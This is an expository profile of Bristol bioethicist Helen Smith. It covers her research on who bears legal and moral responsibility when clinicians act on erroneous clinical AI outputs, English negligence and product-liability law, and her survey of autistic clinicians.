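# Helen Smith: from nursing to the ethics of clinical AI at the University of Bristol

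## Her path from nursing to healthcare ethics at Bristol

Helen Smith is a registered nurse and bioethicist at the University of Bristol's Centre for Ethics in Medicine. Most of her research concerns clinical AI, which is software that processes information about a patient and gives a clinician an output to use in care. Her central question is who should be held responsible when a clinician acts on a wrong output and the patient is harmed. A nurse or doctor who makes a bad decision may have to defend it before a professional regulator, a statutory body that can strike them off its register, but the company that built the software faces no such body. Smith thinks the resulting division of blame is unfair to clinicians. Her papers on the subject cover negligence law, moral philosophy and what guidance clinicians should have.

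She has also written about robots that change their behaviour over time, inclusion in research, and the working conditions of autistic clinicians. She counts the ethics of space exploration among her subjects.

### Training and posts

Her University of Bristol profile page, *Dr Helen Smith*, lists her qualifications as Dip. H. E. (Diploma of Higher Education), RN (registered nurse), BSc, MA and PhD. The University does not publish the subjects of the diploma, BSc or MA, or where and when she took them. It also does not state where she worked as a nurse, in what field or for how long.

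The first firmly documented step is her doctorate, which Bristol awarded on 27 September 2022. Her thesis, *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making* (2022), began with the problem that she could find no case law or legislation in England and Wales specifically about negligence in the use of clinical AI. She therefore asked how existing law would divide liability between the clinician and the developer, the company that builds and supplies the system, and how to allocate ethical responsibility between them. She used legal analysis for the first question and ethical theory for the second, and ended with a proposal for sharing responsibility.

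A project like that needs supervisors from more than one discipline. Jonathan Ives trained in philosophy and is now Bristol's Professor of Empirical Bioethics, a field that combines evidence about what people do and think with argument about what they ought to do. The University of Bristol says he works where ethics meets social science and has particular expertise in method. He has been Smith's most constant collaborator, first as supervisor and then as co-author of every paper discussed in this section. Giles Birchley, another supervisor, is also a former nurse. According to the speaker's note for his talk *Ethical decision-making* (2021), he worked in children's intensive care before he turned to academic bioethics, and he has studied how clinicians, ethicists and lawyers use the idea of a patient's "best interests". Andrew Charlesworth, the third supervisor, is a legal academic at Bristol.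 With another co-author, Kit Fotheringham, Smith developed risk pooling, a scheme in which those who build, supply and use a clinical AI system pay into a fund for harmed patients.

Smith next became Research Associate in Engineering Ethics, still within the Centre for Ethics in Medicine but working closely with Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Her post was part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Functionality Node, a project within a £33 million programme from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. From November 2020 to April 2024, the project brought together social scientists, ethicists, computer scientists and engineers to study systems "with evolving functionality", meaning systems that can change what they do to suit a new situation. Bristol gives no start date for Smith's post, but a paper she wrote with colleagues on the project came out about a fortnight after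 her doctorate, so she must have started before the degree was awarded.

At the programme's first international symposium, near Edinburgh in July 2023, Smith received an early career award for Responsible Research and Innovation, with a £4,000 grant towards her research, as the TAS Functionality Node reported in *Clinicians and AI use* (2023). Bristol's research portal lists an unnamed prize dated 11 July 2023, the day the symposium opened, so it is almost certainly the same award.

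Her current title is unclear. In August 2026 her profile page listed her as Honorary Research Fellow in Bioethics under "current positions" and, further down, as Honorary Senior Research Associate in Bioethics. In November 2026 the University of Bristol's research portal used only the second title. The biography on the August profile is out of date. It describes her as "currently" the Research Associate in Engineering Ethics, but the project behind that post ended in April 2024. It also describes her research on autistic clinicians as under way, and Bristol dates that project to between October 2022 and January 2023, so the biography is probably several years old.

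An honorary title at a British university is normally an unpaid affiliation, and Bristol does not mention any other job. She has continued to do research. The day after the robotics project closed, she began a pilot study of professional guidance for clinicians who use AI. From January to April 2026, she and Ives led a workshop project for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health profession regulators. On 9 June 2026, her Centre congratulated them in the University of Bristol's *News in 2026* (2026) for the resulting report.

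### Robots, trust and the word "autonomous"

Smith's colleagues on the Functionality Node included researchers who study machines. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, was a co-investigator, and he later joined Smith and Ives in calling on regulators to write guidance for clinicians who use AI. Kerstin Eder, another co-investigator, is a computer scientist who works on verification, which means checking that a system does what its designers specified. Arianna Manzini, an ethicist, worked with Smith on trust and inclusion and had left the project by summer 2023.

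With Eder and Ives, Smith wrote a paper for the journal *AI & Society* arguing that engineers should stop calling highly automated systems "autonomous". According to the TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby*, their example is the T-800, the robot in the first two *Terminator* films. It adapts, its functions evolve and it makes decisions, so if any machine deserved the word, it would be this one. But they conclude that it is not autonomous, because another agent sets its overall goals and limits, and it can work out how to carry out a mission but cannot choose the mission.

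They then consider what happens if people call these systems autonomous anyway. Calling a system autonomous treats it as a moral agent, and people expect to be able to hold moral agents responsible for their bad decisions. Nobody can fine or jail a computer, so people would be blaming something that cannot be held responsible and overlooking those who designed, developed and operated it.

A roboticist could reply that "autonomous" in engineering only means working without moment-to-moment human control, and that no engineer intends a moral claim by it. This seems a fair answer to the point about the T-800. It is a weaker answer to the worry about blame, because a court or a newspaper can misunderstand the word whatever engineers mean by it. Whether they do is a question for evidence, and the argument here is conceptual. The habit of using the word is certainly hard to break, since it is in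 the name of the programme Smith was working in and in the title of a review she published in 2023.

She presented that review at the Edinburgh symposium. In *Ethics of Trust/worthiness in Autonomous Systems*, Smith, Manzini and colleagues (2023) carried out a scoping review, which maps a body of literature rather than trying to settle a single question. They looked for the ethical worries that adaptive systems raise, the principles at stake, and what the people involved with such systems need in order to trust them.

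The TAS Functionality Node describes most people's trust in technology as naïve, because they do not understand the technology and rely instead on their trust in its maker and seller. They can also rely on experience, since a kettle that has worked for three years will probably work tomorrow. Past behaviour is a poorer guide when a system's functions change over time. In a scoping review of the literature, Smith and colleagues found that the main sources of trouble were that nobody can adequately explain these systems and that their behaviour fluctuates. Most writers favoured "ethics by design", which means building in ethical requirements from the start, together with enforceable standards backed by regulators and the law, though a scoping review cannot show whether this remedy works.

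Both characteristics matter for clinical AI as well, and Smith's papers on healthcare come back to them.

In *Inclusivity in TAS research*, published just after her doctorate, Smith, Manzini and Ives (2022) describe how they tried to practise equality, diversity and inclusion in their own project. They argue that responsible research and innovation, a movement to make research itself ethical, cannot succeed if researchers neglect who takes part, because the neglect may harm both participants and the research. They recount their discussions while designing the studies, the changes they made to recruitment, and their plans for the rest of the work. They do not measure whether the changes brought in a wider range of participants.

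### The survey of autistic clinicians

Smith used some of that thinking in a survey she ran at the same time. In *Reasonable adjustments for autistic clinicians*, Smith, Shaw and colleagues (2025) asked what autistic health professionals in Great Britain need from their employers and what they get. Under the Equality Act 2010, autism may count as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on someone's daily life. The employer must then make "reasonable adjustments", changes that remove or reduce the disadvantage. What is reasonable depends on the need and on the employer's resources.

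The survey was online, anonymous and open for four weeks from 20 October 2022. The team recruited through social media and peer support groups, and accepted people without a formal diagnosis because many face barriers to getting one. Following the inclusivity paper, they let people answer most of the demographic questions in their own words. Respondents had to be in clinical practice and registered with the regulator for doctors, the regulator for nurses and midwives, or the regulator for a group of other health and care professions. After the team removed two students, 82 people remained: 59 doctors, 13 nurses or midwives and 10 from the other professions. Smith coded the answers line by line and grouped them into themes, and Ives checked about a tenth of the coding.

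Of the 82, 44 had asked their employer for adjustments and 28 had agreed some adjustments. The written answers fell into eight themes, from getting a job to the exhaustion and burnout that some respondents described at the end of a shift. Much of what people wanted was cheap, such as interview questions in advance, written messages instead of phone calls, notice before a move to another site, and legible name badges. One respondent used toilet cubicles to be alone for a few minutes because there was nowhere else to go. Several had quietly made their own arrangements, either by choosing a specialty that suited them or because they were senior enough not to need permission.

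Smith and colleagues suspect a vicious circle. Because noise, interruptions and office politics bother everyone, a manager may not see why an autistic colleague should get special treatment for them, and the colleague, expecting that reaction, never asks. They recommend that employers actively help work out adjustments for each person and review them from time to time. They also think patients would benefit, since a workplace that understands its autistic staff should be better at recognising autistic patients. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

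The authors compare their figure of 34% with agreed adjustments to official figures for England in 2022, when 72% of health service staff with a recorded disability had adequate ones. The gap is striking, but the official figure covers people whose disability is already on their staff record, whereas the survey's 82 include 38 who had never asked for anything. The authors say that selection may explain part of the low figure. They also acknowledge that they could not exclude duplicate or ineligible entries because the survey was anonymous, and that doctors are over-represented, probably because a network of autistic doctors helped with recruitment. The study is good evidence of the kinds of difficulty that exist but poor evidence of how common they are, and the authors claim roughly as much by calling it pilot work.

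### The terms of the debate

Smith's work on clinical AI depends on a handful of words that people often use interchangeably. An invented case helps to separate them.

A nurse on a surgical ward is looking after a man at night, two days after his bowel operation. The hospital has bought a program that uses his temperature, pulse, blood pressure and test results to recommend how closely to watch him. It recommends routine checks every four hours, but he is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse is worried by his colour. She follows the recommendation because the program uses more data than she could hold in her head, and by morning he is in intensive care.

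The program is **clinical AI**, which takes in information about the patient and gives the nurse an output but never touches the patient. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that read a cancer patient's record and gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments. Software that only reports a probability also counts, because a clinician who cannot check the probability will rely on it in the same way.

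A system is **opaque** when the way it reaches its output is hidden from some or all of the people involved, or is too complex for them to understand. The nurse can read "every four hours" but cannot see which results led to it. If a colleague had told her this, she could ask why. Smith and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning may also give a different answer tomorrow for a patient who has not changed. More explanation does not necessarily help, because a busy person can absorb only so much. They concede that their argument is weaker for a system that clinicians can really understand.

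**Accountability** is the obligation to explain one's decisions to those entitled to ask. The patient, the nurse's employer and her regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council, can all ask the nurse why she waited. They may not be satisfied with the explanation that "the computer recommended it".

**Responsibility** is the duty to act correctly, together with the blame or praise for what follows. Before the event, the nurse had a duty to look after the man's health; afterwards, people judge what she did against a standard. Smith, Birchley and Ives call these prospective and retrospective responsibility, and they describe the retrospective kind as a form of accountability. Several parties can be responsible at once, so the nurse's responsibility does not remove any held by the company that wrote the program.

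**Liability** is responsibility that a court can enforce, usually by ordering compensation. The man might sue for negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty of care. If he recovers fully and never sues, the nurse may still be responsible, and her regulator may still ask her to explain her actions, but no court will order anyone to pay. If he sues and wins, the hospital will probably pay, because an employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work even when it has done nothing wrong.

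## What her literature review and legal analysis found

Smith found the legal gap that underlies her doctorate while reviewing the literature, and she published her review in July 2020. That year she and Kit Fotheringham, of Bristol's Law School, also published an analysis of the likely outcome of a negligence claim.

### The literature review

In *Clinical AI*, Smith (2020) asked whether a clinician may use an opaque system, and what worries writers had raised about opacity, accountability, responsibility and liability. In February 2018 she searched nine databases covering healthcare, law, ethics, computing and general science. She also searched the websites of the regulators for doctors, for nurses and midwives, and for other health and care professions, and added relevant reports she came across. This produced 185 separate items. She kept 36 after screening the titles and abstracts, and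 26 after reading those 36 in full. An outside academic checked a tenth of the search results.

She accepted only sources in English and limited legal discussion to the law of England and Wales, because comparing countries would have made the review unmanageable. She aimed for work from the previous ten years but cared more about an item's value than its age, and a few of the items she discusses date from the 1980s. She also excluded items whose arguments she judged weak or incoherent, so another reviewer running the same search could have chosen a different set of 26 items.

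The literature showed an imbalance in accountability. Clinicians have a regulator, but developers have only ethical codes, such as that of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The society can do little more than expel members, who can then keep writing software.

Smith found three situations in which opacity causes trouble. In the first, the developer understands the system but the clinician does not. In the second, the clinician also lacks specialist knowledge of the patient's condition, and so cannot tell good advice from bad. In the third, not even the developer understands the system, so nobody can account for its output before a clinician uses it.

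Her example of a clinician without specialist knowledge comes from a 2017 investigation of Watson for Oncology by the journalists Ross and Swetlitz. At a hospital in Mongolia, doctors with little or no training in cancer care used Watson and followed its suggestions almost every time. Watson scored each treatment but could not explain the scores. In South Korea, an oncologist named Kang sometimes asked Watson about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. It would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug he normally used only when the cancer had spread there, and cite a study of patients whose cancer had spread.

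Kang could see the mismatch, but a generalist might not have. The report does not show that any patient in Mongolia came to harm, and a doctor with no cancer training might have done worse without Watson. But it does cast doubt on IBM's position that Watson only makes recommendations and the doctor decides, because a doctor who has no means of disagreeing with a recommendation has little part in the decision.

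Smith began her answer to the first question with the professional codes, which require clinicians to be able to justify what they do. A clinician who cannot explain a system's output cannot fully explain a decision to act on it. Testing could make up for this by providing evidence that the system is accurate and safe, but the clinician would need to know that the testing was appropriate and sufficient. Smith found nothing in the literature on how a clinician could know this. She concluded that it is currently not permissible to use an opaque system in clinical decisions without suitable validation.

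This argument depends mostly on validation. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it acts, and they justify this by pointing to trials. If trials are enough for a drug, then the reason to reject an untested AI system is its lack of evidence rather than its opacity. Smith's conclusion is compatible with this, because her "no" was provisional and depended on the state of testing in the literature she had gathered by 2018.

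She also considers the objection that clinicians are opaque too. An experienced doctor cannot always explain how she reached a judgment, and a patient told he has a melanoma does not usually question the dermatologist before agreeing to a biopsy. Smith replies that the dermatologist has a professional duty to account for her practice, while the software and its maker do not. This is true, but a patient whose dermatologist used AI can still question the dermatologist, so the reply supports regulating developers more than it supports refusing opaque tools. Smith raises the question of regulating developers but does not answer it.

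She acknowledges the review's limits. Writers used so many different words for opacity that searching was difficult, and adding more search terms did not help. She treated all kinds of AI together to keep the focus on how clinicians use the systems. She suspected that she had missed good material because people no longer publish ideas about technology mainly in academic journals. For the same reason, she included journalism such as the Watson investigation. The search was also more than two years old when the review was published.

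Smith found very little on liability. The one discussion of English negligence law she cites dated from 1991, and the law had changed since then. A House of Lords committee had wanted the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, to examine whether existing legislation was adequate, but Smith found no sign that it had started. If the question were left to the courts, someone would have to be harmed before the law became clear.

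### A negligence claim, step by step

In a paper in *Medical Law International*, Smith and Fotheringham tried to predict how a court would rule. Smith summarises their findings in a short position paper on her doctorate. Developers might be protected from claims because the clinician uses the system. Clinicians are vulnerable because of the rule of *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act". A court might decide that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, but the patient could struggle to prove causation. Smith calls the analysis speculative, which is fair, since they had no decided case to work from.

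The nurse on the surgical ward followed the program although her patient's colour worried her. To win damages, the patient must prove every step on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true.

The patient must first show that whoever he is suing owed him a duty of care. The nurse and the hospital plainly did. The developer never met him, and where a relationship is new to the law, a court asks whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough ("proximate"), and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Foreseeability is easy to show because the program's purpose is to influence how closely nurses watch patients, but proximity is harder because a nurse stands between the developer and the patient.

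The next element of negligence is breach, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English test for it. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Courts apply the same approach to nurses. If the experts agree that any competent nurse would have gone back sooner to a patient with such poor colour, whatever the program recommended, this nurse was in breach. If he had looked well, and careful nurses on similar wards routinely relied on the program, she might have met the standard even though the recommendation was wrong. To succeed against the developer, the patient would have to show that it designed, tested or supplied the program carelessly, and one bad recommendation would not prove that.

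Then he must prove causation. Suppose the experts think that hourly checks would have caught the sepsis by one in the morning, and that early antibiotics would have given him a 60% chance of avoiding intensive care. He has then proved his case and receives full compensation. If the chance was only 40%, he gets nothing, because English courts do not normally compensate a patient for losing a chance of a better outcome. Against the developer, he must also show that a particular fault in the program led to the recommendation, and if the program is opaque he may never find the fault.

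Even if he manages all that, the developer can argue that a registered nurse, with the patient in front of her and free to ignore the program, chose to wait. If the court accepts that her choice was a new intervening act, it breaks the chain of causation between the developer's mistake and the harm. The developer is then not liable for the harm, however badly it built the program, but the nurse can still be held liable.

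The defence is weaker if the nurse acted reasonably. Courts are less willing to find a break in the chain of causation when the later act was reasonable or was what the first party should have expected, and the developer sold the program so that nurses would act on it. A nurse who acted reasonably is also not negligent, so the patient may have to pursue the developer or the hospital, with all the problems of proof, and may recover nothing. Smith and Fotheringham have good reason to think that the clinician is the easiest person to sue, but that does not mean she will usually lose.

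### "Accidental injustice" and the criminal law

The two of them returned to the subject in 2022 with a paper on remedies for defective AI aids in England and Wales after Brexit. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) cited both earlier papers for the view that the clinical user may well carry the burden of liability because, they argue, the clinician would be the person closest to the risk of harm. They wrote of this outcome, "We don't think that's on. At all."

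Fotheringham and Smith argue that the courts cannot solve the liability problem. Judges extend negligence law a little at a time and cannot radically change its tests to suit AI, so "crushing" liability could fall on clinicians. Developers profit when their products succeed but do not share the risk of failure, so they have less reason to put patient safety first. Fotheringham and Smith want Parliament to legislate for risk pooling, and professional guidance for clinicians in the meantime.

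They offer two precedents to show that Parliament will change the rules where ordinary negligence law serves victims badly. The Compensation Act 2006 introduced joint liability for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident. Clinical AI would be harder to legislate for, because a car crash is obvious, while a sick patient may deteriorate even if the software was right.

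The article also goes further than Smith's earlier summary, which described clinicians as "at risk" of a claim. According to the article, courts would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm arising from software defects. The case of the nurse who behaved reasonably suggests that the earlier wording is safer.

Smith and Ives (2026) stated the liability finding most strongly in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, a guest blog for the Professional Standards Authority in May 2026. They wrote that their legal analysis had found a risk of clinicians being held responsible for using an incorrect output, "to the point of being held criminally accountable", because the clinician chose to follow the recommendation. They did not name the work that contained this finding. Smith's summary of the 2020 paper, the abstract of her thesis and "Accidental injustice" all discuss negligence,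 which is a civil matter, and none mentions a crime.

One possible route in English law is gross negligence manslaughter, which a clinician can commit if a breach of duty causes a patient's death. The prosecution must also prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death and that the conduct was bad enough to be criminal. Choosing to follow a recommendation would not be enough. The statement may be right about an extreme case, but Smith and Ives give no argument for it, and it is not an established finding of the negligence research.

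### Other lawyers on the same problem

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), based mainly at York and Bradford, reached a similar conclusion about who is exposed to liability. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* compares the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. The clinician absorbs the liability for an AI system's recommendation but has little control over how the system produced it. In their example, a program advises starting insulin. The doctor may not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgment.

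Their explanation is more practical than the one about intervening acts. A claimant's lawyer will choose the defendant who is easiest to beat and able to pay. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence than a claim against a software company, and the doctor's employer would pay the damages. But the employer pays only because the court has found the doctor at fault, and that finding remains against her. She or her employer could try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. They would first have to establish that the developer was liable to the patient, and the developer may have excluded such claims in its contract.

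Lawton and colleagues also suggest changing the software. It could predict the likely outcome of each treatment, or highlight the most relevant data, and leave the decision to the doctor and patient. They accept that the doctor would probably still be liable, but think it would be fairer to hold her responsible for a decision she had really made.

Bartlett (2024) disagrees with Smith and Fotheringham about clinicians, arguing in *Clinical negligence in an age of machine learning* that they should not ordinarily be considered negligent for following AI recommendations. He also thinks developers are unlikely to owe patients a duty of care, which probably lies with the healthcare provider. In the surgical ward case, this would shift the focus to why the hospital bought the program, how it tested it, and what it told the nurses. Lawton and colleagues also mention claims against hospitals for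 failures such as poor training.

Smith's research question was about the clinician and the developer, which made it easy to overlook the hospital. Yet the hospital often decides whether a nurse has the program. Smith and Ives seem to have moved towards recognising the hospital's role. In the 2026 blog, they write that an employer who tells staff to use AI could share responsibility for any resulting harm.

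Clinicians also worry about the opposite mistake, ignoring advice that turns out to be right, and this becomes more pressing as the systems improve. Berz cites a Microsoft diagnostic system that got up to 85% of a set of case studies right, while the rate for experienced doctors was less than a quarter of that. She argues that a doctor is still not negligent simply for declining to defer to a machine with a better average. The legal test is what a human being could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and good overall figures can hide systematic harm to minority groups. In her view, a duty to use or follow AI arises only if an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge it.

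This is close to Smith's insistence on validation, but Berz puts more of the burden on the institutions that approve the tools. She also partly answers the problem of proof, arguing that existing case law allows a court to draw an inference against a party that controls the relevant information and fails to keep or disclose it. If the hospital had deleted the record of what the program received that night, it should not benefit from the deletion. The inference would be less useful against a developer that kept everything and still could not explain the output.

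### Whether the law has changed

The basic position has not changed since Smith and Fotheringham wrote. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, published a statement on liability for AI harms. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing contract and tort law will govern most cases and is flexible enough to cope. That is a more optimistic view of the common law than Fotheringham and Smith's. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights two points that bear on clinical AI. Professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI, and a developer may take on a duty of care by continuing to update its software. The second point would help patients get past the first step of a claim against the developer.

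The statement does not bind any court, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. Another firm, Marks & Clerk, observed in 2026 that doctors and hospitals did not know what standard they had to meet because there was still no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI.

Reform is more likely to come through product liability. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the producer without proving that anyone was careless. However, software supplied on its own, for example as a download, appears not to count as a "product", although Marks & Clerk say the point is not entirely settled. Software built into a physical device is more likely to count, so the surgical patient's rights could depend on whether the program came inside a bedside monitor.

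In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), Medical Protection asks the government to classify AI systems as products under a strict liability regime. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. It gives two invented cases. In one, a radiologist reassured by an AI review misses signs of lung cancer on an X-ray. In the other, a GP follows a program's advice to raise a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin, and the patient has a serious bleed.

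Medical Protection wants the developer to share liability in both cases, but does not claim that the doctors should escape it. The GP in the warfarin case might still be liable, because the patient had told the practice about a recent bout of diarrhoea and vomiting, which can strengthen the drug's effect. The program seems to have worked from her blood tests, but the GP had this extra information and could have used it.

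Parliament has not yet changed the 1987 Act's approach to liability. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 deals with product safety and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), has no specific proposals for reforming strict liability. Since June 2025, manufacturers of AI medical devices have had to monitor them in use and report serious problems, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). Such rules may prevent some injuries, but they do not determine who compensates an injured patient. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems.

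In July 2025 the Law Commission launched a review of product liability, taking up at least part of the work that Smith could find no trace of. In *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), it described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose" and recognised that opacity may make it very hard for claimants to prove a defect. It published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026, which its *Product liability* page summarises. Software and AI systems would count as products however the customer receives them. In cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. The existing defences would remain, with updates for digital products.

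These are only proposals, and the consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The law may change first in Northern Ireland, where Medical Protection expects the European Union's new product liability rules, which expressly cover software, to apply from 9 December 2026.

If the proposals became law, the man on the surgical ward could sue the developer without proving that it had been careless. He might still lose, because a program that is right about nearly every patient may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, even though it was wrong about him. But if he could prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused his injury, the nurse would no longer be the only one he could easily hold liable. If he sued the hospital instead, it would have a better chance of recovering part of the damages from the developer.

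## Her ethical case for sharing responsibility with developers

Smith felt that the result of her legal analysis was unfair to clinicians, and she turned to moral philosophy to see whether she could challenge it. In a position paper written during her doctorate, Smith says she looked for cases where developers and clinicians had accepted joint responsibility for a system, or had at least negotiated how much weight to give its recommendations, but found none. Instead, she found that developers released their systems and told clinicians how to use them. She developed the argument for sharing responsibility fully with Birchley and Ives in their September 2023 paper in *Bioethics*.

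### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others also caused, which protects the technology and its makers instead of the person.

Smith and colleagues argue that developers put clinicians in this position. Their example is IBM's claim that Watson for Oncology only recommends and the doctor decides. Nobody minds this division of labour until treatment goes badly and the doctor takes all the blame, even though the point of buying Watson was to process more evidence than a doctor can.

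### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between prospective and retrospective responsibility. Clinicians have both: professional codes set out their duties beforehand, and fitness-to-practise hearings deal with breaches afterwards. Smith and colleagues argue that developers should have both too:

1. A developer builds clinical AI to influence decisions about patients, so it takes on a duty of care towards those patients, as a clinician does.
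2. Someone is responsible for the consequence of an action if, and only if, they acted voluntarily and the consequence was reasonably foreseeable.
3. The developer acts voluntarily, because nobody forces it to make the system.
4. It is foreseeable that the system will sometimes give a harmful output, and that a clinician will sometimes accept one unwittingly.
5. The developer is therefore responsible for many of the resulting harms, alongside the clinician.

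The two conditions in the second premise come from Giuliana Fuscaldo, who used them in a 2006 paper on whether genetic ties are morally binding. The clinician seems to meet them too, since she can refuse to use the system and knows that it can make mistakes. But Smith and colleagues think she is less free than the developer. They imagine a case where she can still refuse, but it would be hard because NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, has said doctors may use the system, the hospital has paid for it, her insurer expects her to use it, and the patient wants her to.

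They also have to explain how a company can have "personal" responsibility. They answer that a group with shared aims and values can have something like a personality of its own. Holding the company responsible also avoids having to find out which employee's work led to a bad recommendation, which would be almost impossible, and that employee could probably not afford to compensate the patient.

The first premise is the most doubtful. A textbook publisher also hopes to influence treatment, but few people would say it owes each patient the duty a nurse does. A narrower duty to design and test the system carefully, and to be open about its weaknesses, would be enough to support the conclusion.

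The second premise seems too broad. A surgeon who operates well may still cause a complication she knew was possible. She acted voluntarily and the harm was foreseeable, but most people would not blame her. Smith and colleagues partly accept this. They say a developer that takes steps to prevent a foreseen harm may be protected if the harm happens anyway. Blame then depends on whether those steps were sufficient, but they do not say what would be sufficient.

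### The pneumonia model

Their main example is a system described by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. A hospital could have used it to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because doctors knew they were in danger, sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The system had no way to take this into account, so it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

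Nobody used the system on patients. If a hospital had, a doctor on a crowded winter ward might have sent home someone who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues would hold both the developer and the doctor responsible, because neither had made sure the patient was correctly identified as high risk.

This is a convincing case for sharing blame, but an easy one. The doctor should have known that the patient needed more care, and the researchers understood the fault without anyone being harmed. A wrong output that looks reasonable would be a harder case.

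Smith and colleagues describe the outputs of an opaque system as "foreseeably unforeseeable". Anyone can predict that some outputs will be wrong and that a few of those will hurt someone, even though nobody can predict each output. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not foresee a particular error, because it foresaw that there would be errors.

However, almost any new technology is foreseeably dangerous if the danger is described loosely enough. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, focuses on unforeseen harm and asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for it. Smith and colleagues could apply a more demanding test by asking whether a reasonable and diligent developer should have foreseen this kind of harm. The pneumonia model's error would count as foreseeable under that test. An error that no reasonable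 amount of testing would have revealed might not, and the argument for blaming the developer would then be much weaker.

### Objections and replies

Smith and colleagues argue that who is held responsible matters even if the patient is compensated and the clinician's employer pays, as it normally does, because a lawsuit can still harm the clinician personally and professionally. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Learning from a mistake can help them recover, but they cannot learn much from an error that nobody can explain.

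Smith and colleagues also say that a developer with no prospect of liability has no incentive to make its product safer than profit requires. This goes too far, because they acknowledge elsewhere that patients could in theory sue the developer, and regulators already check AI products that count as medical devices.

Another objection is that the clinician is in charge and that part of her job is to spot bad advice. Smith and colleagues answer that a clinician can question a colleague's reasoning but not an opaque system's. She is using the system because it is supposed to detect things she would miss, so when she disagrees with it, it may simply have detected one of those things. She is at fault if she follows the system when it is wrong or rejects its advice when it is right.

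This works well when the clinician has no other information, but less well for the nurse on the surgical ward, who was worried by her patient's colour. Smith and colleagues would probably agree, since they think it fair to blame a clinician who is reckless or follows an obviously dangerous recommendation.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that, under English law, a professional's poor understanding of an AI tool is likely to support an argument that she did not use reasonable care. Smith and colleagues treat the same fact as a reason to blame her less. The two views conflict if nobody could have explained the tool to her, but they are compatible if she could have learned how it worked and did not bother.

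One suggestion is that developers should build systems clinicians can understand, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has called for in high-stakes decisions. Smith and colleagues concede that this would weaken their argument, but doubt it will happen. They cite Rudin's observation that black-box models are already used throughout society as a sign that the ideal is not yet attainable. But the use of black boxes does not show that developers had no alternative. A better reason for doubt is their point that a busy clinician can absorb only so much explanation. They support training for clinicians, but point out that the curriculum is already crowded and that training cannot show a doctor whether a particular output is correct.

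Finally, a developer might warn users that the system makes mistakes. Smith and colleagues think this "user beware" notice discharges some of the developer's responsibility but not all, because the developer can foresee that clinicians will miss some errors. A warning to double-check everything is little help to a clinician who has no means of checking. This seems right about general warnings, but a specific one, such as "do not use for patients with asthma", would give the clinician something to act on and shift more of the responsibility to her.

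They add that if clinicians must take all the blame, their safest course is to refuse to use AI, and patients then lose any benefit. There is some support for this from the National AI Commission, which was advising the government on regulating AI in healthcare. At its second meeting, members agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. But a clear rule that clinicians were always liable would remove that uncertainty without making the burden on them any fairer.

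### Do these systems keep learning?

Smith and colleagues assume that a system's answers may change as it learns, and that developers cannot wait for a perfect system, partly because systems need to be in use to improve.

Few regulated products fit this description well in 2026. In the UK, a significant change to an AI medical device may require a new assessment. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, published by the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), records a February 2026 discussion among people from industry, clinical practice and regulation. Some worried that continuous training would count as a series of significant changes. A possible solution is a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer sets out in advance what it may alter and how it will check the result. The MHRA supports these plans, but UK device regulations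 do not yet formally provide for them. A product that retrained itself after every patient would therefore fit the rules less well than one that changes when its developer releases an update.

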